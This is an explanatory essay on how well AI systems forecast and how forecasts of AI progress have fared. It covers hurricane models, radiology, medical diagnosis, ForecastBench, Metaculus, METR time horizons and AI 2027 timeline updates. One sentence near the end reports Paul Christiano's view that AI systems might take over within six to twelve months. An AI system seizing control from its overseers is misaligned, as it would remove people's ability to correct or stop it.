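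Hurricanes are difficult for a system to learn to forecast because the records cover only about 5,000 storms, whereas AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games. Global air currents steer a storm, but its strength depends on small-scale processes around its core, so forecasters have traditionally used separate models for track and strength. DeepMind trained one network on both the storm records and nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data. The network could therefore learn how the atmosphere behaves from ordinary days, and needed the storm records mainly to learn what is peculiar to hurricanes. Its developers do not fully understand why it predicts strength so well on a grid of 28 km squares, which is far coarser than the grids specialised hurricane models use.

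The model also has to express doubt. It produces 1,000 forecasts for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, by feeding the network different random numbers. DeepMind's 2025 paper on the method, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trains the network with a score that extends the Brier score from a single event to a quantity such as wind speed:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

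$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the actual value. The bracketed term is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives winds of 90 and 110 knots a 50% chance each, and the wind turns out to be 100. The squared error is 0.25 across the 20 knots between 90 and 110, for a total of 5. A confident forecast of 110 has a squared error of 1 across the 10 knots between 100 and 110, for a total of 10. The network therefore scores a lower error by spreading its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain.

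### Results against the official forecasts

On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind says this improvement would have taken a decade at the previous 20 years' rate of progress.

The live results are better evidence, because nobody could have tuned the model to them. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports forecast errors up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength as well as the official forecasts did, but both were less accurate than a forecasting aid that blends the best models and corrects their biases.

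*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Center's forecasters began using the model in 2025, so they could see its predictions. Experts with access to the model therefore did no better on storm paths than the model alone. The gap had been less clear the previous year. In slides about Hurricane Melissa, NOAA, the Center's parent agency, rated the model "comparable to or slightly better than" the official forecast.

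But the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. A forecast that swings east and back every six hours is hard to use for an evacuation, so forecasters wait to see whether a shift lasts. During Hurricane Lowell in 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but at first its predictions shifted far more from one run to the next. The forecasters' caution raises their average error, although some of it may help people decide whether to leave.

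DeepMind's success doesn't mean that any network with enough weather data will beat the experts, because other learned models have done much less well. Lowry notes that in 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues describe a persistent tendency among AI weather models to underestimate storms in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026). Their correction cut the error to about a third of its original size in tests on the 2025 season.

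### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten years, until 2026.

He was partly right about reading images. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the other, a program first rated each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest rating and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

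| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The program also reduced readings by 44%, with hardly any more false alarms. The difference between 82 and 93 later cancers could easily be due to chance, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. Still, the trial shows that one radiologist with a program can usually replace two without one. It doesn't show that the program could work alone, because a radiologist read every scan. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the figures for later cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

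AI systems that read medical images have also performed worse at hospitals they weren't trained on. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, and it did noticeably worse on X-rays from a third. The network could tell almost perfectly which of the two systems an X-ray came from. Since one of them had far more pneumonia patients, the network could improve its score by identifying the hospital system instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

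The forecast about the job was wrong. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa (2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, and that average pay had risen 48% since 2015. In one study, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. When reading gets faster, hospitals may order more scans. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an article from that August with the same conclusion, that AI had changed the work without eliminating it.

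Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His clarification is reasonable about the technology, but the advice was still bad, since a student who followed it in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising demand for radiologists.

### Diagnosis in an emergency department

Diagnosing a patient is a broader skill than reading one kind of image. Many studies test diagnosis on published puzzle cases, which are unusually hard and have already been edited into a clear story. In 2025, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues added a harder test in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, using the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department exactly as staff had typed them.

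OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors each gave a second opinion at three points in the patient's stay, using only what the record contained at the time. Two other doctors graded the opinions without knowing who had written them. The figures show how often the opinions from o1 and each doctor included the right diagnosis or something very close.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | Doctor A | Doctor B |
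|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| After an emergency doctor's examination | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| On admission to a ward | 80% | 76% | 68% |

The o1 model outperformed both doctors at every stage, with its largest lead on arrival, when the least information was available. Among the 79 patients, it beat the better doctor by nine cases on arrival, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance, and by three on admission. Two doctors also cannot represent the whole profession. But o1 dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then.

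Using the written record favours a language model, because a doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, and can ask another question. In this study other doctors had already examined the patients and chosen what to write down, so it tested only the reasoning that follows an examination. It also didn't measure whether anyone would have recovered faster, which would require a trial like MASAI.

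### AI forecasters and the July 2026 parity claim

Forecasting elections, wars and prices depends even more on the outside world than diagnosis does. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, gives programs 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are about data series, such as whether a measure of inflation will rise, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The answers cannot leak into training data because nobody knows them when the questions are posed.

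In October 2025 superforecasters still had a clear lead over language models. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. A month later *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) claimed that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater matched superforecasters. The system searches the news, uses a supervising program to reconcile several forecasts of the same event, and then corrects for biases typical of language models.

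The Forecasting Research Institute made its own claim in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, looks up recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. On the market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median, the first time the institute had seen an AI system do so.

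Cassi's result had an overall p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, but the institute calls them more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

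### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison since 2024. It asks a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots the same questions. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 50% and the bots 41%, the score is about −20.

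| Contest | Bots' average score | Clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last score means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability only about 0.3% lower than the professionals did, for example 49.9% instead of 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so the professionals' lead was far from statistically significant. The bots' progress was uneven, and they did worse for most of a year before they caught up.

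In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. De Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

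He says he changed his mind because judgement matters less than he had thought. People often rely on it because proper research takes too long, but a program can do in half an hour what would take him a week. On one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Goldberg's rule also beat people through more thorough use of the available facts rather than better intuition.

### Old baselines and copied prices

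Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the parity claim within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new programs with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024, on different questions. They worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, though research has found that teams do better.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contests already avoid most of this problem, because their professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season. In the spring contest, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Good Judgment cited the Metaculus contests in July as evidence that people led "by a large margin", but the two results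 from 2026 do not support that.

Copying is a more serious problem. On market questions, programs in ForecastBench's main contest can see a recent market price, so a program can score well by copying that price and adding nothing of its own. Bastani and colleagues disclosed that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

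*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compares 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them. Because a few of the 527 would look good by luck, Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested and found none that was reliably better than the price.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with average squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 below the market's. Copying the market price can't produce a lower error than the market's, so copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters had also seen market prices. The objection about copying is much stronger for ordinary models. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned about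 71.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its output, relied on it. Superforecasters did better. For instance, they gave a September 2025 cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. A 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0064, compared with 0 for a 100% forecast, so this advantage was very small. The best AI systems are probably about as accurate as professionals on short-term questions of this kind, but most entries on the leaderboard are not.

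### How much room is left above the best forecasters

If programs and professionals now forecast equally well, both may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass people at forecasting. He estimates the highest achievable score in three ways, using a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professionals 35 and perfect foresight about 100.

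| Assumed gain of AI over the best people | Highest score | Average forecast for an event that will happen, if the market is at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As large as prediction markets' gain over simple statistics | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the gain of Samotsvety, a leading team, over professionals | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the handicap that chess programs can give champions | 85 | 62% |

A gain from 50% to 62% is smaller than it looks. If a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, and the average forecast for events that do happen is $m$, then the expected Brier score on questions that start at 50% is $(1-m)/2$. That gives 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19 for the three rows, compared with 0.25 for the market. Even on the most generous estimate, about three quarters of the uncertainty would remain. Alexander thinks such gains would still be valuable, because people who consult a market usually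 want to know whether a chance is nearer 55% or 75%.

The estimates are also fragile. The limit of 65 comes from adding 15 points to a score of 50 for Samotsvety, which is based on the group's own account of its record and is 15 points above professionals. A reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. That is only five points above professionals, and adding five more gives a limit of 45. The chess analogy is weaker still, because the value of a pawn has no connection to how predictable wars are.

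Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, argues that forecasts have little room left to improve. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues. If thousands of traders with money at stake can hardly improve on forecasts based on a team's record of wins and losses, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

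Alexander objects that football leagues work hard to make results unpredictable, with salary caps and rules that give weak teams the best new players. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this and repeated the analysis using only games between winning and losing teams. The best market's typical error was 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the simple model. Alexander's better argument is that politics is more predictable than sport. Compared with answering 50% every time, professionals on Metaculus reduce the Brier score by 0.13, while markets in the football study reduce it by only 0.04.

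That comparison shows how much forecasters already know about politics, partly because many questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. It doesn't measure how much is left to find. Reeves's evidence has a similar gap, because it compares methods that people devised and so cannot show what all of them miss. Professional Go players hardly improved for 66 years, even though they were not near perfect play. Hurricanes are also chaotic, yet forecasts of them suddenly improved by as much as a decade of ordinary progress would have brought. Both cases favour Alexander's view that some room for improvement remains, though neither shows how much there is in politics.

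Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, programs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought the programs still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. Questions about causes are harder to score because researchers can't rerun history with one event changed. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

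### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to pursue also involves a forecast, but the result may take years to appear and people may never agree on its worth. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this skill in *TASTE*, where the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

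Guessing would get 50%, or 46 pairs, right on average, and luck often moves that total by five pairs either way. The best model got about 55 right, which is only modest evidence of skill, especially since it was the best of several. Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two other recent models also scored close to 50%.

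The experts' verdicts are not a perfect standard, since people scored 77%. A model could be right where it disagrees with them, though that is a generous reading of scores so close to guessing. Checking this would mean funding the rejected proposals too and waiting to see what they produced. Developers who want to train this skill have the same difficulty, because they have no large collection of finished projects with agreed verdicts.

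## Forecast revisions in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of AI progress take longer to check than forecasts of elections or inflation. But by October 2026, many AI forecasts from 2025 could be checked, and most of those had been too low.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people each time, unlike AI Impacts' surveys. The panel has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The economists and the industry experts gave much the same forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

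Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with events fourteen months later. The table combines Todd's figures with others from the panel. LiveCodeBench Pro consists of contest programming problems. The "80% time horizon" measures how hard a software task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI have essentially solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030? | 23% of experts and 6% of the public said yes | 94% by September 2026 |
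| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, above most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average in all three groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
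| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% in most forecasts | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

The title of Todd's article, which says that "almost everyone" underestimated AI, is a slight overstatement. AI Digest's respondents correctly forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd and most of the panel answered at least half a year later, with more information, but expected a score below 40% for the end of 2026. Superforecasters also didn't always expect the slowest progress. In spring 2026, they expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030 and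 the public in 2037.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point. (The panel's median expert also expected white-collar jobs to grow by only 2% by 2030, against 6.8% if the earlier trend continued, but that forecast is still open.) Revenue could beat expectations without a large effect on GDP, because $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of American GDP. In the existential risk tournament, caution similarly made forecasters less accurate on AI benchmarks but more accurate on slower-moving questions.

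### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark percentages don't show how much work a model could do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a more intuitive unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculates it as follows:

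1. Professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The model attempts each task several times. A program scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$:

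$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

4. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because the fraction equals ½ when $t = h$. The constant $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon, $h$, of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The chance of success is 80% at the task length $t$ where $(t/h)^k$ equals ¼. If $k$ is 0.86, $t$ is one fifth of $h$, so GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 27 minutes.

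The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that horizons had recently been growing tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because part of the speed came from rapid increases in companies' spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and those increases could not continue for long.

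In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. The record was then about five hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly under 20 hours, and raised that figure only a little to allow for the faster recent pace. Todd compromised in a similar way in 2025, forecasting about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

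### What the time horizon leaves out

The name misleads many people. A model with a five-hour horizon usually finishes much faster than a person would, so it doesn't necessarily work for five hours. It also doesn't succeed half the time on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

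The estimates are also very uncertain. One of the measure's main developers writes for METR (2026) that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and that its "true" horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and it guessed how long people would take on many of them. By May 2026 it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so its existing tasks could not have settled Cotra's forecast.

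A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The tasks used to measure horizons are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs depend on colleagues, background knowledge and goals that are not fully specified.

Even among software tasks, each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes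 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth on METR's graph could partly reflect models crossing this range, where difficulty barely rises.

This casts little doubt on the broad trend, since horizons have grown from seconds to hours and an error of a factor of two hardly matters over that range. An error that size matters far more to anyone using the trend to predict when a whole job will be automated. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

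METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth was still exponential for some capabilities, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared there. But the models did badly on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

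### Extrapolating in log-odds

Todd names another cause of slow forecasts, which is that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark looks trivial but may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Log-odds make the comparison precise. For a score $p$,

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rise from 2% to 4% increases the log-odds by 0.71, from −3.89 to −3.18. A rise from 10% to 20% increases them by 0.81, from −2.20 to −1.39, but a rise from 10% to 12%, which is also two points, increases them by only 0.20.

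Scores often behave this way because a benchmark usually has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A model that improves steadily will solve only a few more problems at first, then many more, and then a few again. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster can assume that every six months it will gain another two percentage points, or that its log-odds will rise by another 0.71.

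| Time after the 4% score | Adding two points each half-year | Adding 0.71 to the log-odds each half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 42% |
| 3 years | 16% | 75% |

FrontierMath provides a rough test of straight-line and log-odds extrapolation. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend by nine months gives about 67% on a straight line and 89% in log-odds, and the actual score was 94%. But this comparison overstates the advantage of log-odds, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in between. Counting only sound problems, the score at the end of 2025 was already about 61%, and from there both methods would have predicted a nearly perfect score. The choice of method matters most when scores are still low, as they were when forecasters made their least accurate predictions.

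Log-odds are also easiest to misuse at low scores, because a few lucky guesses can change the forecast substantially. On a test of 300 problems, a score of 2% means six correct answers. If the model had happened to get nine, the later rise to 4% would be a step of 0.30 instead of 0.71, and the forecast for three years ahead would fall from 75% to 20%.

The method also assumes that progress continues at a constant rate and that 100% is achievable. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. That is a step of 0.79 in log-odds, no larger than going from 10% to 20%, but the best score reached only 74.5%, a step of 0.13. Other extrapolations on logarithmic scales have a similar problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, Todd used the model's results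 on Anthropic's capability index to predict an 80% time horizon of about six hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The prediction was about one doubling too high, which looks small on a logarithmic graph but represents several months of progress.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes AI automating all coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The group meant it as the most likely course of events, and a forecaster's most likely date can be well before their median date.

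In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and combined the results into an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation was behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The time horizon was on pace compared with the curve the group had meant to publish, but at 66% of the predicted pace compared with the one it did publish, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging them individually rather than by category gave 75% even in February, though Lifland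 and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse indicator.

The scenario's 2027 events fall about 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the events would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than this simple calculation gives, because spending on computing power and the number of researchers could not keep growing so fast.

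The Project graded its own work, and most of its boldest predictions concern 2027 and could not yet be checked. Still, a scenario that many people had dismissed as extreme was closer to what happened than most of the panel's forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The Project defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland and the Project's other forecasters expected it later. The group had also begun to rely less on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

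Evidence from inside Anthropic changed their minds. A small METR team spent 11 weeks there, interviewing about 15 staff and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It measures improvement with a version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

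In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the increase they infer. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November 2026. The speedup also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

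They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that show a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
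| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All the participating forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They attach substantial caveats. The dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and called its attempt to explain why its own model had been wrong highly preliminary. It also thought that staff might exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, and got only 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If 80% of that smaller acceleration came from AI, the effect would be 1.3 instead of 1.7. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the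 reasoning.

Most of the methods depend on the same year of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. The earliest date is the least reliable because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just failed, and those runs may have matched November's figure for the wrong reasons.

### Objections to the update

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed position within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model, if this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate,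 that alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24, leaving a factor of about 1.5, out of the total 1.9, for everything else.

Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times by the same arithmetic. The figures are not fully comparable, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant and the Anthropic polls asked about speed-up in general. But the gap is so large that the polls are very weak evidence.

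In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that many people who revised their forecasts should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2022 gave transformative AI by 2040 a 25% chance, now thinks AI systems might take over within six to 12 months.

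### Why some forecasts say 2027 and others 2050

The panel's forecasts are much later. Between April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the year when artificial general intelligence would exist, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

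Those dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the expert median is a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the even-odds date in the late 2050s.

The difference in milestones probably explains only a little of the gap from 2027. A superhuman AI researcher needs to master only one profession, so it could well come years before the panel's milestone. However, the November forecasters also gave at least a 35% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and such a system would easily outperform a 90th-percentile professional. The price limit and the wait for a public release might add a few years, but not two decades. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence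 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise concludes that people who use the same definition and see the same data still disagree a great deal.

The panel also answered before that autumn's mathematical results and METR's visit to Anthropic. That timing can't explain most of the gap either, because Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by then, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

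A larger part of the disagreement is about what success in AI research implies for other work. The November forecasters expect automated researchers to quickly remove the remaining obstacles, including those in fields where AI is still weak. If they are right, the first profession to be automated matters much more than the number that remain. The panel's dates can be defended on the grounds that its definition covers every occupation, so the date depends on the slowest one to automate. Many occupations offer few clear results to learn from, and better AI researchers would still have to wait for patients to recover or court cases to end. Tadepalli similarly argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so it should hardly move someone who expected progress to stall after that stage. Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that even AI research includes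 work that is slow to automate.

Slow updating has probably played a part too. A forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests slow updating. Panel members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, although several of their benchmark forecasts had already proved far too low. All three of the AI Futures Project's updates in 2026 moved its dates earlier, which suggests that it had also been reacting late.
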